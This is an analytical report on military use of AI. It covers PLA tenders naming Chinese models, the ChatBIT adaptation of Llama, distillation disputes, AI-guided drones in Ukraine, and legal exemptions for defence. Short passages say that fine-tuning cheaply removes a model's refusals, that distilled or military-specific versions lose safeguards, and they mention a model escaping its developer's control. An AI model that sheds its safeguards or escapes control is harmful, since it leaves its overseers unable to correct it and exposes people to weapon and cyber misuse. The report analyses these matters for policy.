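Contracts with a published value totalled $535.5 million over the two years, or about $268 million a year. The Pentagon plans to spend about as much each year on the Maven Smart System alone. The Chinese total excludes classified contracts and the roughly one in four public contracts with no published value. The last eight months of 2024 had about 20 per cent more notices than the same months of 2023, so the PLA was probably buying more.

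CSET's earlier study *Harnessed Lightning* used 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020, according to *IBM Watson leaves China in defeat*. The study included Chinese middlemen who bought foreign data or components and resold them to military units and sanctioned arms companies. It concluded that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA buy off-the-shelf technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad.

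Both studies use "AI" broadly. McFaul and colleagues include drones, simulators and data-processing systems, and the leading private winners made speech software, satellite-image software and drones. The studies' figures are therefore a better guide to the PLA's wider supply of military technology than to its use of models such as DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in military tenders

The PLA's requests to suppliers indicate what it wants to do with AI. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024 and finds projects for combining sensor data, improving sensors and helping commanders make decisions. Many of the projects had short deadlines, which let the PLA test an idea cheaply before committing to it.

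More recent notices name specific commercial models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises several of these notices, which two committees of the US House of Representatives found.

| Date of notice | Models named | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A military office network |
| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen | Development work for a command system |
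| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building AI agents on an isolated network |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A training range for cyber operations |

In the last notice, the military said it wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in exercises. All five notices are evidence of what the military wanted to buy, but the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

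Research papers are weaker evidence of military use than tenders, because a laboratory can test a model that no unit ever adopts. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a study by China's Academy of Military Sciences in which a target-recognition model ran on tactical hardware and worked with drones, ships and unmanned submarines in a simulated operation. The delay between commercial release and military use can be calculated for GenAI.mil, but not for these models without the dates on which units began using them.

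The House committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees took the visits as a sign of a link between the unit and Zhipu, with "moderate confidence", but did not report what the visitors discussed. The PLA can use Zhipu's published models without the company's help, but a direct relationship would allow Zhipu to adapt future models to the unit's needs.

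American companies use some of the same models. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen on computers in the United States for customer support and has paid no Chinese developer. The same family of models can therefore be used for customer support and to help build a Chinese command system, without Alibaba, Qwen's developer, seeing the data in either case.

### Llama and the limits of a licence

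A military laboratory can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on its own computers without an internet connection. It can then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as military reports and the answers an officer would want. Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) estimates that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of compute.

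In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They built it by adapting a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's licence prohibited military use. When Reuters reported the work in November 2024, Meta called it unauthorised but had no practical way to stop it.

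ChatBIT is evidence that licences are hard to enforce, but it is weaker evidence that Llama strengthened the PLA. The researchers reported that it performed well against other models, but they did not explain how they measured its performance or say whether any unit was using it. Meta argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered beside China's own spending on AI. The later tenders support Meta's argument, since they name only Chinese models.

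Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and it later extended the permission to some allied governments. Given the timing, Meta had probably planned the change before the report. Until then, its ban on military use had mainly restricted organisations that respect American licences, such as US defence contractors. The change removed a disadvantage for American forces but did nothing to restrict the PLA.

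An open-weight developer has even less control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. Anthropic knew who its customer was and could refuse to supply the next version. Meta's only options were to withhold future models from everyone or sue a foreign military laboratory. A developer that wants to enforce its use limits therefore has a reason not to publish its weights.

Commercial competition gives the United States a reason to release open-weight models. The House committees found that American businesses choose Chinese open-weight models for their price, performance and ease of customisation, and recommended building an American alternative. If American developers published models good enough to win those customers back, the PLA could download them too.

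### Distillation

Rivals can learn from a model's answers even if its parameters are secret. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning steps, the student can also learn some of the teacher's methods.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) gives an example of distillation, or training one model on another's answers, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024 researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve a version of Qwen. The team could reuse each o1 answer without paying OpenAI again. Distillation can therefore make up for some of the compute that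 Chinese developers lack because of American chip limits, though training the new model still requires chips.

Chinese military researchers also train their models on the output of American commercial ones. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, most of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for a system that monitors social media.

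Some of the work that Reuters describes is ordinary compression, which need not involve an American model. For example, the National University of Defence Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone that had lost its communications. Compression may be the more important military use of distillation, since a drone cannot carry the hardware that a large model needs, and restricting access to American models would not prevent it.

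GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku are also far from the frontier. A narrow military task may not need a frontier model, so tighter controls on the newest models could come too late to prevent uses like these.

Distillation also weakens the original developer's safety constraints. Anthropic, which does not sell Claude in China, warned that a student model may lack the teacher's safeguards. The company has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the warning is reasonable because a student trained only on answers to coding questions could learn to write better code without learning when to refuse.

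### The dispute over how much China copied

In September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu now uses abroad). The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The developers allegedly got around bans on Chinese users through resellers known as "transfer stations", and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked them.

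The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work, but the number of tokens alone is not enough evidence for that. DeepSeek has said it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of that. But a small amount of data can have a large effect late in training, when a developer teaches a model to reason through problems. The Shanghai team was trying to do this with about 10,000 examples.

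The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so it cannot have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), a foreign ministry spokeswoman said she had not read the reports but attributed China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation.

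Borrowing does go both ways. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. But building on a model published for others to use is different from using resellers to get around a ban. The ministry's comparison is therefore a better response to the general complaint about distillation than to the complaint about how Chinese companies got access.

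Chinese officials were less dismissive in private. An American official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. The official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

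The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but no company has published such a comparison for its leading model. Supporters of Washington's view also have to explain how Chinese developers could train competitive models at all, since distillation works only with a good model design and enough compute. Distillation is a more convincing explanation of how China stays close behind than of how it could take the lead, and the Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on it could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

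### Which way the influence runs

The Chinese military mostly draws on civilian AI and does little to shape it. When the PLA names DeepSeek or Qwen in a tender, it is choosing models that a company has already built for other customers. Its contracts also look too small to influence a large developer. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is more than sixty times as much per year as all the PLA's AI-related contracts with published values.

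Military demand also doesn't seem necessary to explain why Chinese developers publish their models. The PLA benefits because it can run them on isolated networks, but civilian businesses also like to keep their data on their own computers. The House committees describe open release as a state-backed strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and report that state funds and subsidised compute have helped developers cover heavy losses. If they are right, rivalry with the United States is speeding up China's commercial race, but more through industrial policy than military orders.

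Military demand has more influence over smaller, specialised firms. A maker of drones or battlefield simulators may design its products around the PLA. Two-thirds of the private suppliers in CSET's sample were founded after 2010, when Beijing was encouraging such firms to enter defence work, but China's whole technology industry was growing quickly then, so many of them might have started anyway. Police contracts seem to have given facial-recognition firms data they could reuse in commercial products, but developers get no data back from a model that runs on an isolated military network.

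## The war in Ukraine and venture-funded defence firms

Ukraine's armed forces give companies data as well as buying their products. In 2026 they let more defence firms train AI on combat images. The war has also drawn in private investors, many of whom used to avoid the defence industry. If military demand is speeding up AI development anywhere today, Ukraine is a likely place, although most of the technology has civilian origins.

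### From racing drones to weapons

Most of the drones that Ukraine builds are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small four-propeller aircraft that a pilot flies using video goggles. Jajcay explains in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that hobbyists raced them before soldiers loaded them with explosives. Ukrainian troops also use Chinese consumer drones such as the DJI Mavic, mostly for reconnaissance. Ukraine imported almost 600,000 light drones from China in 2024, according to *Game of drones* (2025), a study by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Ukrainian factories also depend on Chinese motors, batteries and electronics. Mass production for civilian buyers had probably made these parts cheap before the war.

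Developers also adapted civilian software for the war. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by a Washington think tank, cites Skydio, an American company whose drones used AI to follow athletes before the company adapted the software for military use. The Ukrainian start-up Respeecher, which made artificial voices for Hollywood, now helps a network of microphones called Zvook recognise the sound of approaching missiles and drones. Many Ukrainian developers start with open-source image-recognition software and retrain it on pictures from the front.

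Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). The defence ministry's plan for 2026 is 7 million. These are a wartime government's figures, but they are compatible with the defence minister's separate figure for deliveries. He said the armed forces would receive 3 million FPV drones in 2025, as Hubina reports in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025).

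Larger figures usually describe what factories could make if they had enough orders. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. President Volodymyr Zelensky later spoke of a capacity of 10 million drones of all kinds. TechRadar's headline, *Ukraine confirms it will produce 10 million drones in 2026*, presents that capacity as planned production.

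### Steering a jammed drone

An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot and receives steering commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the pilot loses control. Many Russian jammers work only within 200 to 300 metres of the vehicle or position they protect, so they cut the link during the drone's final approach. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

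AI guidance lets a drone finish an attack without its radio link. CSIS describes a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law that combines a camera with a small computer and costs $50 to $100. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A neural network updates the target's outline as its apparent size and angle change. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammer's range, the drone can continue the attack after losing the link.

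The software is much less capable than a general-purpose model. It can usually steer a drone into a tank but cannot reliably pick out the tank's weakest point. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of that year's production. OSW judged in October 2025 that the technology needed more work before wide use, but Trench Art, a military news site, says that large-scale use began in FPV drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

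Russia found another way to counter jamming, without AI. From the summer of 2024 it used drones that send video and receive commands through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds as they fly. Ukraine had tried such drones in 2023 but dropped the idea in favour of AI, then returned to it in 2025 after the Russian versions proved effective. The cable adds cost and weight and can snag on obstacles. But it lets the operator see the target and call off the attack until the last moment, which is impossible with an AI-guided drone that has lost its link.

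Jamming therefore gives both armies a reason to reduce human control. In the systems CSIS studied, a person still chose the target. Ukraine's defence ministry now also describes missions in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts according to its instructions. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports Zelensky's warning that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

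### How often the drones hit

The best-known claim about AI guidance is that it raises an FPV drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The figures come from CSIS's interviews with soldiers and manufacturers. Several interviewees agreed on them, but manufacturers want to sell the modules, and nobody appears to have compared similar missions with and without AI. Articles that repeat the claim, such as Breaking Defense (2025), add no independent evidence. Defense One (2026) reports that The Fourth Law says its module makes a hit four times as likely.

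Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, logged his FPV drone team's flights during six months in Ukraine in 2024 and 2025. The team flew the drones by radio control, without AI.

| Drones | Share that hit the target | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jajcay's team, missions flown | 43% | Team's own record |
| Jajcay's team, including missions it had to decline | 20–30% | Team's own record |
| Typical radio-controlled FPV missions | 10–15% | CSIS interviews |
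| Skilled pilots with radio control | 30–50% | CSIS interviews |
| AI guidance | 70–80% | CSIS interviews |

The benefit of AI depends heavily on the pilot. Jajcay's team lost 31 per cent of its flights to enemy jamming. If AI had turned all of those losses into hits, the team's success rate would have risen from 43 to 74 per cent. The higher rate is within the range CSIS reports, but it is 1.7 times the original rate, not three or four times. AI might also have prevented some pilot errors, but it could not have saved a drone that was jammed before the pilot found a target, or one whose explosive failed to detonate. The fourfold gain is more plausible for beginners, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the AI functions in a day or less.

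Better accuracy reduces the cost of each hit. If every attempt has the same chance of success, a 15 per cent success rate means an average of about 6.7 drones per hit. Jajcay puts the cost of each flight at about $500, so a hit costs about $3,300. At 75 per cent, a hit takes about 1.3 drones and costs about $800, even with a $100 module on each drone. For a team as good as Jajcay's, the cost would fall by less, from about $1,160 to $810.

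A hit also does not always destroy the target. OSW estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV strikes fail to do so, partly because of armour. Most of the targets Jajcay's team attacked had already been struck by another weapon, often a mortar whose shells cost less than $100.

### Training AI on combat footage

Ukraine's collection of training data began with volunteers, who in 2022 labelled footage from roadside cameras to train AI to recognise Russian vehicles. When the fighting moved away from those roads, they turned to drone video. Their team, Avengers, became part of the defence ministry's work on Delta, the digital map that Ukrainian units use to follow the battle. By early 2025 the team was letting vetted developers, such as drone makers, train their models on selected parts of its data, according to CSIS.

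Ukraine widened access to its battlefield data in 2026 through two main programmes. In January it launched the Dataroom, a secure system built with Palantir where Ukrainian defence firms can train and test their algorithms, according to Gosselin-Malo's *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (2026). More than 100 companies had access by June. In March the cabinet approved rules for sharing such data with foreign partners, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026).

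The other programme, Avengers Labs, opened more widely to Ukrainian companies in August. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers* describes a collection of 5 million labelled images of targets such as tanks, artillery, soldiers and drones. Companies must sign a licence and have no owners, managers or businesses linked to Russia. The ministry says software trained on the collection detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in drone video, but does not say how often the software mistakes something else for a target.

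Britain was the first foreign government to join Ukraine's AI training platform. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry invited proposals from up to a dozen companies. They will work inside a secure system and cannot download the platform's images, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its troops. Janes (2026) names Sintela as one of the British companies in the first two projects and says that Britain is considering using the data to identify targets and support decisions.

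Much of the collection's value comes from its labels rather than its size. Training a model to recognise tanks requires images in which somebody has marked the tank, preferably in different seasons and under camouflage. The ministry says a private company could hardly build such a collection itself. At 30 frames a second, 5 million images would fill only about 46 hours of video, whereas the company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone AI on 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*.

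Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that the Russian defence ministry also has its own platform for drone developers, with more than 40 organisations taking part. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the number is an official claim.

The Ukrainian ministry names only military uses for its data. Britain's AI minister has spoken of protecting "critical infrastructure at home" as well as the armed forces, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology* (2026). That could eventually mean products for power stations or ports. Chinese facial-recognition firms released more commercial software after police contracts that gave them rich data. A similar effect in Ukraine would depend on whether companies may reuse a model trained on military images in a civilian product. This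 is unclear for the Dataroom, because public announcements do not set out data rights or commercial terms, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*.

Skydio's X10D drone is better evidence that the war has improved a civilian product. Russian jamming defeated the company's older X2, which it had designed around US military requirements from the early 2010s. Skydio staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times and used what they learned in the X10D, which was designed mainly for commercial customers and public-safety agencies. It resists jamming and can navigate without satellite signals at up to 300 metres, ten times the previous limit. This account comes from the company, and some of the improvements might have happened anyway, but it is a plausible case of technology moving from sport to military use and back to civilian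 buyers.

### The investment boom

Bego considers Russia's 2022 invasion a major cause of investors' renewed interest in defence technology. The war showed that cheap commercial products could matter in battle and led governments to spend more on their armed forces. New companies such as Germany's Helsing and America's Anduril now compete with the few large contractors that had dominated the market since the Cold War.

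Venture investment in defence has grown quickly from a small base. A Chatham House paper reports that venture investment in dual-use AI in the European Union rose by about 80 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Five new European funds specialising in defence technology opened in 2025, bringing the total to 13. The American bank JPMorgan Chase said it would invest $10 billion a year in US national security and resilience. Investment in defence technology is still about three times as high in the United States as in NATO's European members combined.

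Frontier models attract far more money than defence start-ups do. At the pace of the first ten months of 2025, American and European defence start-ups would have raised about $9.2 billion over the full year, less than a thirtieth of what large US cloud companies spent on infrastructure. The $9.2 billion includes funding for companies that do little work on AI.

Bego also gives a broader figure of more than $48 billion for all private defence investment in 2025. Even that is less than a sixth of the cloud companies' spending. The broader figure is less certain, because the paper cites a market report published in August 2025, before the year ended.

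Ukraine's own drone industry is smaller still. OSW reports revenue of up to 100 billion hryvnias (about $2.4 billion) in 2024, enough to make the industry profitable after losses in 2022. The number of new aircraft companies registered each year rose from 41 to 183 over the same period. But the industry's 2024 revenue was less than a hundredth of what the cloud companies spent on infrastructure in 2025.

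### Better weapons or better AI

Most of the demand from Ukraine seems to produce specialised weapons. The Avengers team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than a single large one. Small models also run on cheap chips, which suits a drone that may fly only once, and developers can retrain them quickly when the enemy changes its camouflage. Frontier developers, by contrast, are mostly trying to build one large model that can handle many tasks.

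Ukrainian companies encrypt the software on their drones because Russia can copy captured hardware within weeks. This secrecy also keeps useful techniques from civilian engineers. Much of the battlefield data, such as images of tanks under nets, has little civilian value anyway.

Some of the underlying problems also arise in civilian uses. A delivery drone or a farm robot may need to navigate without satellite signals and identify objects in poor light, using a small computer. Bego suggests that targeting software could help oil and gas companies monitor remote sites. Progress on these problems would advance robotics and image recognition but would do little to help a frontier developer train a better language model.

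Military demand could also help AI more broadly by attracting people and investors to the industry. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded the drone company Perennial Autonomy, which The Insider's *General AI* (2026) calls one of the key firms in Ukraine's adoption of AI. If engineers later leave such companies for civilian ones, they will take their skills with them.

Bego points to Israel, where many technology workers served in the armed forces. By some measures its AI industry ranks seventh in the world, although its economy ranks 29th. Military service may partly explain this, but the ranking doesn't show how much is due to service rather than to the country's universities or its access to American investors. Ukraine's new companies are also much younger than Israel's. In the United States, the places that received the most research money during the Second World War saw their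 largest gains in patents many years after it ended.

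## AI laws that exempt the military, and agreements between states

The European Union's AI law places some of its strictest requirements on companies that sell hospitals software for ranking emergency patients, but none of these requirements apply to companies that sell armies software for ranking targets. American state legislators have made a similar but less sharp distinction. Armed forces instead work under rules that their own ministries write, and under agreements between governments that mostly have no legal force.

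### The European exemptions

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act of 2024, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries, and applies even if the product was originally civilian.

Legislators explained the military exemption in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to each member state. Defence also falls under public international law, which the legislators considered a better framework for decisions about lethal force.

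The exemption's boundary is harder to draw than the wording suggests, because the Act covers police work to protect public security but not national security work, and a counter-terrorism unit may do both on the same day. A future court ruling could also narrow the exemption, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that privacy law covered a British scheme under which phone companies passed bulk data to intelligence agencies, even though the scheme served national security.

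The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention in May 2024. The convention states that "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." According to the European Commission's proposal for joining the convention, on EU Monitor, this exclusion follows from the organisation's Statute, which keeps defence out of everything it does. States negotiating outside the Council of Europe could write a treaty without such an exemption.

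The convention's national security exemption is looser. Governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. A government may also choose to apply the convention to them anyway, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) overstates the exemption by calling it a "blanket exemption". The conditions are hard to enforce, as critics say, because a government that uses the exemption has no duty under the convention to report on the exempt activities. The official commentary extends the exemption to every type of entity, including contractors, though the Council of Europe (2024) notes that the commentary is not an authoritative interpretation.

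### One model, a hospital and an army

Suppose a developer sells a general-purpose model in the EU. A hospital's supplier uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency, and an army's supplier uses it to rank possible targets.

The Act covers the model itself, because the developer also sells it to civilians. The developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. An army that runs the same model benefits from this work without being subject to the law.

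The Act treats the two systems built on the model very differently. It lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, so once the high-risk rules take effect, the hospital's supplier must manage risks throughout the product's life, keep automatic records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital must assign trained staff to oversee it. The supplier must also report it if the software ranks a dying patient last, and a regulator can investigate. Neither the army nor its supplier has to report anything under the Act, even if the army's software mistakes a school for a barracks. The model's developer might not find out about the mistake either, just as Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude Gov.

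Small changes to the example alter the result, mostly because of Recital 24.

| Change to the example | Result under the Act |
| --- | --- |
| The army buys the hospital's triage system for wounded soldiers | The army's use is exempt, but the supplier must still comply for civilian sales |
| The supplier sells one surveillance system to both the army and the police | The supplier must comply, but the army's use is still exempt |
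| The army lends its image-analysis software to a flood rescue service | The Act covers the rescue work, and the rescue service must make sure the software complies |
| The developer trains a special version of the model for the army alone | Probably exempt, though Article 2(3) covers AI "systems" and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models |

The exemption matters most for safety when a developer makes a special version of its system for the military. That version may refuse fewer requests than the civilian one, and tests on the civilian version would not cover the difference. Without a special version, a large developer gains little from the exemption, because it has to comply for its civilian customers anyway. Companies that sell only to armed forces, such as many of the new European drone and targeting firms, gain much more.

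### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers rather than the uses of their models, so selling to the Pentagon does not exempt a developer from either law.

California's SB 53 imposes its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. New York's legislators followed SB 53 in most respects but set a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

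SB 53 exempts the military through its definition of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer must therefore plan for a criminal using its model to attack a power grid, but not for the Pentagon lawfully using it to attack an enemy's. If a developer drops its own use limits to accept the Pentagon's any-lawful-use clause, SB 53 does not replace them.

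SB 53 still covers other risks from military customers. Thieves who stole a model while its developer was preparing a military version would not be engaged in lawful federal activity, so the developer would have to guard against them. It would also have to report an incident in which a model escaped its control and killed someone. But a developer can report only what it knows, and federal secrecy law may stop it from telling state officials what happened on a classified network. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security.

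US states could do little more to regulate military AI, because the Constitution makes federal law override state law. California, for example, cannot tell the Pentagon how to fight. Congress can, but so far it has mostly let the Pentagon write its own rules.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense introduced Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean judgment about when and where to launch a weapon that then picks targets by itself. Contrary to what people often assume, it doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve every strike.

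The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Most of the AI-guided drones in Ukraine would be semi-autonomous, since the pilot picks out a tank and the software steers the final approach. A drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because the directive does not count choosing a type of tank as selecting a target.

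The difference matters because most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before troops receive them. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff join both reviews. The third official is the research chief (Emil Michael during the dispute with Anthropic) in the first review and the acquisition chief in the second. They have to confirm, among other things, that the weapon has been tested realistically against an enemy trying to defeat it, that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot stay within its limits of time and area, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

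Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these reviews. So are systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, if they fire only at equipment and a person can intervene. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not apply to cyber operations, although writing and running attack code is one of the military tasks language models are best suited to.

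Targeting software that draws an operator's attention to possible targets counts as semi-autonomous under the directive, as long as the operator decides which to attack. The officer who described accepting Maven's suggestions one after another was formally making that decision each time. Officials currently tend to look for autonomy in the drone that carries the explosive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should extend its definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select targets and direct force without an operator.

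The directive is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's wish for new commercial models within 30 days of release. If a weapon's algorithms change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, the weapon must go through both reviews again. Even smaller changes require tests to make sure that safety features still work. The technology in a weapon must also be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which is difficult with a frontier model that government lawyers themselves have called a black box. Applying these rules faithfully would keep most new frontier models out of autonomous weapons for a long time. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not stop the Pentagon from using new models for reports and planning.

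Outsiders cannot tell how honestly the Pentagon applies its rules on autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that, months after the directive's 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to name any weapon that had gone through a review. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive never defines an "appropriate" level of judgment or says who decides it. The Pentagon may also lack the staff to apply its own standards. Weapons that use AI must follow its responsible-AI strategy, but Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), citing a GAO study, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

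### The missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also restricts what vendors may do to models after delivery. Trump wanted the new version to account for rapid advances in AI and to respect the chain of command. The new version also had to be consistent with the rest of the memorandum, which calls for faster adoption but also for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

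The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December, three months after the deadline. It may be late, or it may have finished the update and kept it private. The 2023 version is still the latest available to the public.

Before the deadline, people disagreed about what the update should do. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called only for tighter definitions. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), worried about haste, asked the Pentagon in a letter how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an enemy might trigger an accident with a hastily fielded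 weapon to make an ally withdraw access to its bases or airspace.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up the organisation that will use such weapons. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memorandum that sets October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. The milestones she lists include new career fields for robotics and the nomination of a commander, but not a revised directive. If Congress does not pass the legislation the command needs, the command's planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

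Congress could put limits into law, which the Pentagon could not revise by itself. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Congress was still considering safeguards. The Center for American Progress recommends including such safeguards in the annual defence bill for 2027 (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

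### What governments have agreed with each other

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, and the UN Secretary-General has asked for a binding treaty by 2026. The talks take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. The General Assembly can vote, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those against. In November 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a new one in committee.

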